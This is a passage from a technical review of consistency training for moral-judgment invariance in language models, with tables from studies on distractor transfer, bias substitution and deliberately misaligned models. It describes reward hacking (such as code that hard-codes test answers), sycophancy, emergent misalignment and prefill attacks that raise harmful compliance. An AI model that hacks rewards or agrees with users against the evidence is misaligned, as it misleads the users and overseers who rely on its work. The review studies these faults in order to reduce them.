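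The conflict arises because the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how much it alters the meaning. Suppose designers train a model to ignore any addition to the ladder story of fewer than 50 words. The model then learns to ignore "He already knew", which is three words long. If they lower the limit to two words, the model will respond to what the neighbour knew, but a 40-word anecdote about rubbish can still change its judgment. No limit works, because some irrelevant additions are longer than some relevant ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task itself. For moral judgment, this means designers can't rely on edit size or word overlap to decide which changes the model should ignore.

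Labelling pairs by their content avoids this conflict. A model can give the same verdict with and without the rubbish, and a different verdict when the neighbour knew. In the earlier linear example of augmentation, well-chosen copies removed the weight on smell and made the verdicts more accurate.

Careless labels can bring the conflict back. Suppose a rewriting program changes "he knew the rung was broken" to "he had noticed the rung looked bad", then to "he felt the ladder was getting old", and finally to "he had never thought about the ladder". A reviewer might accept each step as a paraphrase. A perfectly invariant model would then have to give the same verdict on the first and last versions, although the neighbour knew about the broken rung only in the first. Allowing the probability to change by up to 0.05 at each step doesn't help much, since the total change over three steps could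 be at most 0.15. Reviewers should compare every rewrite with the original story, not the previous version.

In other cases, better pairs can't remove the conflict because the text is ambiguous. If Maya notices "a strange smell" in the shed, it could be rubbish or gas. A model that ignores the smell will sometimes miss a danger, and one that reacts to it will sometimes change its judgment because of an irrelevant detail. A user's opinion is ambiguous in the same way when it might rest on facts the user hasn't mentioned. The agnostic label is right for these pairs, and the best response may be to ask for more information.

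Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether training on examples with truly irrelevant changes would help. They rotated and shifted the digits slightly during training and added noise. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the edited images, but those trained against large amounts of noise still did worse than an ordinary model. The training still included noise strong enough to hide a change of digit, so this result doesn't show whether well-chosen changes would be enough by themselves.

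They also found that models trained to resist noise up to one limit had little resistance beyond it, but their excessive invariance extended further. A model trained at a limit of 0.2 was more likely than an ordinary one to miss changes of digit at 0.3 and above. It is uncertain whether language models trained on a narrow set of distractors behave the same way, but Chua and colleagues saw a possible sign of it when their trained model became worse at tasks that required repeating a user's mistakes. The dependent pairs in a test should therefore include kinds of relevant fact that never appeared in training, such as a broken promise or withdrawn consent, even if every distractor in training was a smell.

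## Testing on distractors that training did not include

Suppose a trained model gives the same verdict on Maya whether or not she passes rotting rubbish. It may have learned to ignore unrelated details in general, only smells, or only the sentences in its training set. Designers need to find out which of these it learned, because users will mention things that no designer thought of. No published study seems to have trained a model on morally irrelevant distractors and then tested it on new kinds. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from work on factual questions, prompt wording and reward models.

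### Five tests of increasing difficulty

The table assumes that every training prompt put a short text about a bad smell before the dilemma and asked for a one-letter verdict.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| New wording | "The bins reeked" instead of "She smelled rotting rubbish" |
| New distractor of a seen family | A blocked drain instead of rubbish |
| New family | The user adds "I think she was wrong" |
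| New position or medium | The smell is in the system prompt, or a photograph shows the rubbish |
| New answer format | The user asks for written advice instead of a letter |

The order is only a rough guide. A photograph of rubbish may be easier to ignore than a user's opinion, because it resembles the training distractors more closely. Designers should change one thing at a time before combining changes, so that they can tell what caused a failure. They should also use new dilemmas throughout.

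Designers could test whether training carries over to a new medium by training on the text distractors that Shaw and colleagues collected and testing on the image distractors. The images had weaker effects than the texts, though, so there is less effect to remove. The answer format needs its own test because a model can improve on forced choices without improving in its written advice.

Each test also needs pairs that differ in a relevant fact, because a model that ignores everything users add would pass all five. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) demonstrates this risk with factual questions, each accompanied by a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the same claim came from a more credible source, Opus 5's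 rate rose to only 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. The claim was correct in half of the questions, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections.

Shapira and colleagues changed a tiny number of weights to zero in open models. This reduced sycophancy across many conditions they had not used to choose the weights, but it also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

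### Leaving out one family at a time

If designers hold out a single family, the result may depend heavily on which one they picked. It is better to let each family take a turn. With four families, such as mood anecdotes, demographic details, user opinions and retellings, the procedure is:

1. Train four adapters, each on three of the families.
2. Test each adapter on new dilemmas with distractors from the family it did not see.
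3. Train a fifth adapter on all four families, to find out how much training can achieve when nothing is missing.
4. Train a sixth on clean dilemmas only, to find out how much any further fine-tuning would achieve.

Let $b$ be the average size of the shift in verdict probability before training and $a$ the average size afterwards. The share of the gain that transfers is

$$\frac{b_{\text{unseen}} - a_{\text{unseen}}}{b_{\text{trained}} - a_{\text{trained}}}$$

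If training lowers sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04 on the trained family of distractors and from 0.20 to 0.15 on an unseen one, the share of the reduction that carries over is $0.05/0.16$, or 31%. A negative share means that training made the model more sensitive to the unseen family.

The figure is easy to interpret here because both families start at 0.20. When the starting effects differ, it depends on whether reductions are measured in absolute or relative terms. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, training reduced the effect of the trained bias by 20 percentage points and the average effect of eight unseen ones by 16, which gives a share of 80%. But the unseen biases started out almost twice as strong. In relative terms the reductions were 86% and 37%, which gives a share of 43%. The relative figure is fairer, because a stronger initial bias leaves more room for an absolute reduction.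 Leaving out one family at a time avoids the problem, because the effects with and without training on a family can then be compared on that same family. For smells, the 0.04 would come from the adapter trained on all four families and the 0.15 from the adapter trained on the other three.

Testing on some families of distractors reveals little about transfer. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the effect of surface edits was too close to the noise floor for training to show a clear improvement. Changes in point of view leave more room for improvement. Designers also need families that really differ. If they count disgusting smells and disgusting pictures as two families, a model can learn from one how to treat the other. They should choose the loss weight and other settings using only the training families, because a family that influenced those choices is no longer unseen.

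Even a careful design supports only a modest claim about new families of distractors in general, because the sample size is the number of families tested. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, training reduced each of the eight unseen biases by between 5% and 71%. If we treat these biases as a random sample, the average reduction has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

### Where training has transferred

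Improvements from training can carry over to new wordings, which are the easiest case. Hejabi and colleagues trained a model on some wordings of a language task and tested it on the others. Performance and agreement improved on the unseen wordings, and generally improved further when training included ten wordings instead of five. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement between wordings rose in 64 of 80 combinations, by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 11.6 points when they trained and tested on the same dataset.

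Training to remove a bias towards certain answer positions also seems to carry over to new questions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained adapters on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. On the new datasets, answers generally depended less on the order of the options, although one of the study's four measures of bias did not improve.

Gautam and colleagues tested new distractors from a family that training had included. A prompt that lists harmless facts about a historical figure can make a model answer as if it were that person. The researchers trained Gemma-3-27B to resist this, using only facts about Hitler, and tested it on 43 other people and characters. After training with BCT, the model no longer took on any of the identities. But none of the consistency methods solved the problem when the facts came after the question instead of before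 it.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) found in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that training models to resist one form of social pressure also helped them resist others. They used GRPO to train models on prompts in which somebody claims authority and asserts an opinion. Each question came with one of two opposing sets of evidence, and the reward favoured answers that followed the evidence regardless of the claim. The trained models were up to 17 points less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested, although the training data did not include this form of pressure. They also did better when the authority was part of a story, as in "My doctor told me X, is she right?" The reward penalised ignoring the evidence, so general stubbornness is a less likely explanation here than in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

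The broadest test of new distractor families is still by Chua and colleagues, although its model, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023. They trained only on prompts in which the user suggests an answer. The table shows how much each feature raised the rate of biased answers after training, in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the last row, it shows the share of answers that changed. The control is a model fine-tuned on its own answers to clean prompts.

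| Feature of the prompt | Untrained | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The model has to explain a wrong answer that it supposedly gave | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An earlier example has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
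| Bets in the examples always turn out as the odds suggest, then one doesn't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about an option's spelling | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Two texts to compare appear in the opposite order | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Of these distractors, the irrelevant fact is most like the smell in the ladder story, and its effect fell by more than half. Training reduced the effect of option order no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because option order adds no text for the model to ignore. The weak result for arguments is less of a failure than it looks, since a model that ignored all arguments would give poor advice.

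BCT reduced the unseen biases by 37% when training used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, included a negated version and varied the suggestion's position in the prompt. With only one version of the suggestion, the reduction was 20%. Most of the benefit remained when the answer format changed. BCT reduced the unseen biases by 30% when the model was trained on answers without written reasoning and tested on answers with it.

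### Varied copies or an added loss?

The training methods that do best on familiar prompts do not always do best on new ones. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* compares two kinds of training under the same conditions, one that only varies the wording of the training examples and one that adds a loss for consistency. The researchers trained four small open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets of tasks that did not appear in training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset had several templates, which expressed the same task with different wording, structure or order of options. None of the test tasks involved moral judgment.

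Four of the methods differ only in how they fill the training batches:

- Single template uses one wording per dataset, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
- All shuffled mixes all wordings and examples at random.
- All in one batch puts every wording of an example into the same update.
- One at a time uses only one template in each batch.

Two other methods add a loss term. PPCL penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for two wordings of the same input. CoIN makes the model's internal states more similar for different wordings of one question, and less similar for different questions that use similar words.

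The table averages the results over the four models. Scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the difference between the best and worst templates' scores as a share of the average score.

| Method | Average template | Best template | Worst template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 56.7 | 68.3 | 36.3 | 56% |
| All shuffled | 59.9 | 68.7 | 41.5 | 45% |
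| All in one batch | 59.6 | 68.0 | 44.1 | 40% |
| One at a time | 59.9 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 42% |
| PPCL | 59.0 | 68.4 | 40.9 | 47% |
| CoIN | 58.9 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 43% |

Varying the wording helped, and the added losses usually didn't improve on it. Five passes through the single-template data did little for the two smallest models, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. The benefit was mostly in small models. Using one template at a time raised Llama3.2-1B's worst score from 21.0 to 36.3 but lowered Llama3.1-8B's from 51.9 to 49.3.

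*Prompt-Robust Language Models* reports a remaining gap of 40 to 57% of performance. The top of that range comes from ordinary single-template training, while the methods meant to improve robustness leave a gap of 40 to 47%. Some of the gap is probably noise, because one test dataset has only 56 examples and 15 templates, so the best and worst scores would differ somewhat by chance. Even so, a user's choice of words could matter a great deal after any of these methods.

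The researchers attribute the differences between batch schedules to conflicting gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight during training. When they computed it separately for each template, at least two templates gave opposite directions for 57 to 64% of the weights. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which depend most on the exact wording. Every update is a compromise between these directions when a batch contains all the templates, but not when it contains only one.

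This explanation is weaker than the percentages suggest. If the signs were random, at least two of the five templates would disagree on about 94% of the weights, so the observed figures also reflect a lot of agreement. The difference it is meant to explain is also small, since the schedules are only 0.3 points apart on the average template and 0.1 on the worst. For moral dilemmas, designers can therefore put both versions of a matched pair in one batch, as a consistency loss requires, without expecting much harm from the schedule itself.

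PPCL's added loss reduced divergence on the tasks it trained on, but only slightly more than shuffling the templates did. For Llama3.2-1B, the divergence between templates on unused examples of those tasks was 0.109 after single-template training, 0.032 after shuffling the templates, and 0.024 after PPCL. On new tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, worse than the single-template model's 0.070. The model had apparently learned that certain wordings of familiar tasks are equivalent, but not how to recognise equivalent wordings in new tasks.

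CoIN failed in a different way. Its loss applies to internal states at the answer tokens, where the model separated questions by meaning about as well on new tasks as on old ones. But the model starts writing its answer from the last token of the prompt, where CoIN had little or no advantage over varied wording. The model may have learned to group prompts by the answers it had just processed, which doesn't help before it has answered. Someone who trains on the ladder story should therefore apply the loss at the token that produces the verdict, and measure it there on new kinds of dilemmas.

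The result may not hold for consistency losses in general, because the researchers tested only one method of each type, did not tune CoIN's loss weight, and left out activation matching. PPCL was also the best method for Llama3.1-8B when scored only on whether the model ranked the right option highest. In addition, the training data had correct labels, which already give different wordings a common target, and dilemmas with no agreed verdict lack such a target. Where labels exist, it makes sense to start with varied copies and to adopt an added loss only if it does better than they do on new families.

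The study may also explain why Hejabi and colleagues' results look so much better. They measured improvement from an untrained model, whereas *Prompt-Robust Language Models* measured it from a model that had already received ordinary fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning teaches a model the expected answer format, and this alone can make it more consistent.

### Transfer between kinds of pressure

Training on one kind of pressure can strengthen or weaken a model's resistance to another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B on one problem at a time and tested it on four. In the table, sycophancy is relative to the untrained model. Distress is a judge's average score, from 0 to 10, when a user keeps rejecting the model's answers. The last column is the extra compliance with harmful requests when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

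| Training | Sycophancy | Compliance with harmful requests | Distress | Extra compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLP consistency) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Disguised harmful requests (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Calm under rejection (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on disguised harmful requests cut sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. But training models to stay calm under rejection raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.49 to 0.87.

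Gautam and colleagues attribute both results to whether the two problems call for the same correction. A user's wrong suggestion and a disguised harmful request both put misleading pressure on the model, and it should go along with neither. But a model trained to stay calm under rejection learns to keep engaging with the user, which is the wrong response to a user who wants help with something dangerous.

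The explanation fits the harmful result well but the helpful one less well. Training on disguised harmful requests didn't make this model refuse more of them, since compliance went from 0.49 to 0.51. A habit of refusal that never appeared in the original setting seems unlikely to carry over to sycophancy. The rows also use different methods, and the researchers had found that activation-level methods increased distress even when the training was on distress itself. So the rise to 5.91 may come from the method rather than the sycophancy data. All these results come from a single model.

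Still, the idea suggests checking, before training on moral dilemmas, whether the correct response to one distractor would also be correct for the other families. The model should treat a foul smell and a user's unsupported opinion the same way, by judging the case as if the added text were not there. Ignoring a user's distress, however, could be right when the distress is unrelated to the dilemma and badly wrong when the user is describing an emergency.

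### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a correction for one bias can push a model towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token to discourage long answers:

$$\tilde{R}(x, y) = R(x, y) - \lambda \, \frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change in either case, so a test with only those questions would not have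 shown the drop.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that the features of the model's answers follow a normal distribution, with variances and covariances in a matrix $\Sigma$. Let $g$ list how much the reward increases with each feature, and let $\beta$ control how strongly training keeps the model near its original behaviour. Training then shifts the average features by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma g$$

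Suppose the features are length and confidence, each with a variance of 1, and longer answers hedge more, so that the covariance is −0.5. If the reward favours both equally, with $g = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, both rise by 0.5. If the designers remove the reward for length, $g$ becomes $(0, 1)$, so length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. Confidence rises twice as much as before, with the same weight in the reward, because the preference for long answers had reduced confidence.

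The usual checks don't catch a correction that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, because they score a fixed collection of answers, while training moves the model towards answers that may not be in it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can tell such a correction from a successful one, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. In their proof, four starting models produce different outcomes with the same reward model and identical scores on the collection. Evaluating the answers that the model writes before and after the correction does distinguish the outcomes, if the evaluation also measures the features that the correction did not target.

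A review of 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. The review also retested one correction for length. Across all answers, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one.

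Moral judgments can show a similar problem without any training. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the result. In one of their 218 scenarios, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. The model is asked in one version whether it would tell the friend to go ahead, and in the other whether it would stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other. Answering yes both times is just as inconsistent, and Lee and colleagues call it action bias.

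Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the eight models (6.3%) but the most action bias (22.7%). Llama-3.1-70B had more omission bias (11.0%) but was consistent in 84.4% of the scenarios, compared with 71.0% for Gemini. Prompts that asked models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and improved overall consistency, but part of the reduction could come from a shift towards action bias. Measuring only omission bias would make that shift look like progress. Training that reduces one bias may also change another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, moral verdicts became less dependent on option order, but the model became more accepting of users' framing.

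Designers who train for invariance should therefore measure every family of distractors before and after training, including those they expect to be unaffected. For written advice, these should include length and agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to r/AmItheAsshole posts whose narrators other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the narrator were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, that verdict was not reliably linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the factual experiment, but nobody has tested it on moral advice, where penalising length could also favour telling users that they did nothing wrong.

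## When training makes a wrong judgment consistent

Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 clean dilemmas and on 70 of the same dilemmas with a smell added. Training the model to repeat its clean verdicts on the altered versions can raise the 70 to 80 but no further, because the model also learns to repeat the 20 wrong verdicts. The table shows one way the pairs might divide.

| Verdicts on the pair | Before training | After perfect copying |
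|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 68 | 80 |
| Right on the clean version only | 12 | 0 |
| Right on the altered version only | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong on both versions | 18 | 20 |

Most of the change is an improvement, since the model now correctly judges the 12 dilemmas where the smell had caused a wrong verdict. But in two dilemmas the smell had happened to produce the right verdict, and the model now gets both versions wrong. The 20 errors are also harder to find, because the verdicts no longer differ within any pair. Before training, a developer who read the 14 pairs with different verdicts would have seen two of the clean errors.

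Copying can also make the model more confident in its errors, because using its most likely answer as the target pushes that answer's probability towards 1 even when the answer is wrong.

### Deliberately misaligned models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to models that behave badly from the start. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to produce 108 misaligned ones, each with one of four faults:

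- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that contains the answers to the tests.
- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow training, here on risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation meant predicting a good rating whenever a restaurant review mentioned "ambiance".
- Sycophancy meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The models learned this from about 20 examples in which the user was right and the model agreed.

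The researchers then applied one of seven consistency methods. Five have the model answer new prompts, then fine-tune it on selected or revised answers. The other two, BCT and ACT, use pairs of clean and altered prompts. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
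|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Best answer from three ways of generating text | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Revised draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Answer with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |

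Reward hacking had started at about 76% and sycophancy at about 78%. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs.

### Selection or a shift in the training answers?

Some of these methods generate several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a simple result about this step. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, keeping the top scorer puts more bad answers into the training set, and drawing more candidates never weakens the effect. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad, the effect reverses. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is bad, and $S_{(k)}$ the highest of $k$ scores. Then

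$$P(\text{the kept answer is bad}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

Suppose half of a model's answers score high, and 60% of these are bad, compared with 40% of the rest. A random answer is bad 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers is bad 57.5% of the time, because at least one of the three scores high in seven cases out of eight. If half of each group were bad, picking the highest-scoring answer would leave the rate at 50%.

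Most of the measurements looked like this last case. In one, the share of bad answers stayed between 47% and 56% over the whole range of scores, and in most others it varied by less than 10 points. Selection could therefore explain only small changes, yet some of the observed changes were large. The researchers also varied the number of candidates for three of the methods, testing Llama-3.1-8B on reward hacking. A single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, worked as well or nearly as well as any larger number. With self-scored answers, reward hacking fell by 22% with one candidate and by 7.3% with sixteen.

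Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is an overall shift in the training answers. Even without selection, a method can produce answers that differ in content and style from what the model usually writes, and fine-tuning moves the model towards them. The results also depended on which model wrote the answers. When an 8-billion-weight Llama model without the bad training supplied half of them, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When a 70-billion-weight model supplied half, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%, so a more capable model isn't automatically a better source of training answers.

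This explanation fits sycophancy less well. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring or revision. The control reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7), while the five methods that generate answers raised sycophancy by 4.1 points on average. Choosing or revising answers seems to contribute to sycophancy. The evidence is weak because only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control in a paired comparison, and most also sampled answers more randomly.

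The contrast may also arise because consistency training weakens variable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Larger models may cheat more coherently, which would explain why reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs with 70-billion-weight models and rose by 23 points on average.

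Moral errors can be stable in the same way. A model that always excuses whoever tells the story will do so whether or not the prompt mentions a smell, and whichever option comes first. Matched pairs that vary only these details would never reveal the error.

### Why the same methods reduce sycophancy elsewhere

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues. The most important difference from Africa and Mani's experiments is probably the starting model. Irpan and colleagues used models with ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually to give answers that people prefer, so the models' clean answers were mostly free of sycophancy. Africa and Mani started from models that already agreed with most wrong answers, and they suggest that these models' clean answers were often sycophantic too.

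Their comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B supports this. Both versions went through the sycophancy training and then the five methods that generate answers. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model, which had no instruction tuning, but fell by just 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. The comparison covers one model family and doesn't include BCT or ACT.

An experiment by Gautam and colleagues provides more direct evidence that the clean answers matter. They fine-tuned models on harmful data under a system prompt that described the harmful behaviour, and the resulting models behaved badly with that prompt but well without it. They then used BCT to train the models to answer with the prompt as they did without it, and misbehaviour under the prompt dropped to nearly zero. These models had also received bad training, but their clean answers were good.

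A loss of ability may have added to the rise in sycophancy with BCT and ACT. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no opinion to agree with. But after training, their models averaged 25.7% with BCT and 28.2% with ACT on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. A model that can no longer work out the divisor can't correct a user who gets it wrong. The same damage could explain part of the large fall in reward hacking, since some forms of cheating take skill. The paper's averages conflict, so it is unclear how much damage these two methods did. The same 482 runs of the other five methods average 52% on MMLU when grouped by method and 33% when grouped by model.

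### Training a model on moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* comes closest to testing these problems on moral judgment itself. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model that learns to argue well about dilemmas also learns to judge them well. They took 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that each contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. They then combined each of the 156 dilemmas that passed with each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 prompts.

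For every prompt, the small model Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments and then judged all 28 pairs of them in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write the winning arguments. The reward did not include the tests that the researchers used afterwards.

On 680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, reversing the options changed 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% after. The other results improved little or got worse. On 1,391 advice posts from the ELEPHANT tests, the model sided with the narrator in both the original post and a version told from the other side 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after. It accepted the user's framing of the problem in 5.2% of cases before training and 7.5% after. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

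The sycophancy measure needs less caution than the framing measure, because siding with both narrators is itself a failure of invariance and can be detected without a judge. The measured rate of accepting the framing depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. When a larger Gemma model scored the same answers, the rate was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The level is therefore very uncertain, although it rose under both judges. The fables have agreed answers, but finding the moral of a story is a different skill from deciding who acted wrongly.

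The training seems to have taught the model a confident style. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of the language, and the share of indirect answers on ELEPHANT fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, which is often the one the user supplied. The model also became less consistent in its other role, comparing pairs of human-written arguments. Its preference changed with their order in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

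Putting four examples in the prompt reduced the effect of option order more than the training did. The researchers tried random examples and also targeted examples that demonstrated resistance to sycophancy or to changes in presentation.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by option order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
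| Sided with both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Clear-cut scenarios called irresolvable (of 587) | 5 | 3 | 103 | 32 |

The targeted examples look best on the first two rows, but with them the model also accepted far more of the users' framing and called more easy cases irresolvable. A developer who measured only the effect of option order would have chosen examples over training, and might have been satisfied even with random examples.

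Two more training runs each changed one part of the method. The main run applied the training signal only to the model's visible answer, while the first of these runs also applied it to the private reasoning. This kept nearly all of the improvement in option order and recovered about 2 points of accuracy on fables, but sycophancy was 3.7 points higher and acceptance of framing 5.8 points higher than in the main run. The second run replaced the novels with machine-written dilemmas. It also kept the improvement, but sycophancy was 4.6 points higher. The conflict between consistency and the other measures therefore doesn't depend on either choice. However, each version was trained only once, so differences of a few points between them could be due to chance in training.

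### Choosing the target

Designers can take the target from several sources, and each has a different cost and weakness.

| Target | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model's clean answer | One generated answer per dilemma | Copies the model's errors |
| A vetted clean answer | Somebody has to read every answer | Leaves out the dilemmas the model finds hard |
| An average over versions | Many generated answers per dilemma | Drifts if most versions contain cues that push the same way |
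| Human labels | Several annotators per dilemma | Reflects the annotators' biases and goes out of date |

The model's own answer is a reasonable training target when its verdicts without the irrelevant context are already good. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. For their experiments on disguised harmful requests, they kept only prompts where the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples.

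Vetting moral verdicts takes more work, but it removes most of the bad targets. Suppose 800 of 1,000 clean answers are right. If reviewers reject 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, 780 remain, and 97% of those are right. However, the model still judges about 20% of new clean dilemmas wrongly, because discarding its errors doesn't teach it the correct verdicts. If it learns to ignore smells in general, it will repeat those errors on the altered versions. For contested dilemmas, reviewers may have no agreed verdict, but they can still reject answers that misread the story or rely on a principle the designers don't accept.

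To correct errors, designers need to put the right verdict in the training set. When the target includes reasoning, they could sample the model's answers until one reaches the verdict that reviewers chose, which keeps the text in the model's own words. If the model gets a dilemma right 30% of the time, this takes about three attempts on average. But a right verdict can follow from bad reasoning, so someone should read the chosen answer. This method is also a form of selection, and when Africa and Mani selected answers with an outside reward model, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points.

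An average over versions is useful when no clean version exists, as with option order. If a model condemns Maya 90% of the time when "wrong" comes first and 60% when it comes second, 75% is a sensible target for both. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, describe a method that allows such targets. The model answers each version many times, and each answer earns the reward

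$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x)$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, $p_x$ is the rate of that behaviour on the version, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the target rate. The target can be the rate on the clean version, the mean over all versions or the lowest rate among them. In the ladder story, with a rate of 0.62 on the altered version and a target of 0.80, an answer of "wrong" earns 0.07 and "not wrong" earns −0.11.

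Since the reward depends only on the verdict, the model can still mention the smell in its reasoning. Imran and colleagues found that training two models with BCT to copy whole clean answers made them less likely to mention a misleading cue that had swayed them. Rate matching mostly avoided this, though one model became less likely to mention the cue used in training. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but the model had to write 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all.

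These experiments all used the clean version as the target, so the averages remain untested as targets. An average also pulls good verdict rates towards bad ones, as in swarm distillation. Imran and colleagues propose an optional extra reward for keeping the reference versions at their original rates. This reward prevents drift during training but doesn't correct a target that was wrong at the start.

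Human labels can correct the model's errors as long as annotators see only the clean version, since a smell might affect their judgment too. Estimating how far people agree is expensive because it takes many annotators. With only ten and a true share of 80%, the standard error is about 13 points, which is large relative to the 18-point shift in the ladder story. Labels and vetted answers also go out of date when developers change their guidelines, a problem that Irpan and colleagues call specification staleness. Generating new answers with the model avoids this, but only if the model has already learned the new guidelines.

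Mixing methods may be most practical. Designers could use human labels where people largely agree, vetted model answers for contested dilemmas, and averages across variations in features such as option order.

### Audits before and after training

Before training, developers should measure the model's accuracy on clean dilemmas with agreed verdicts. With 200 dilemmas and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. They should then look for a pattern in the errors, such as leniency towards the narrator. If the same error appears in every version of a dilemma, consistency training is unlikely to remove it. Africa and Mani recommend first reducing sycophancy by other means, such as ordinary supervised training.

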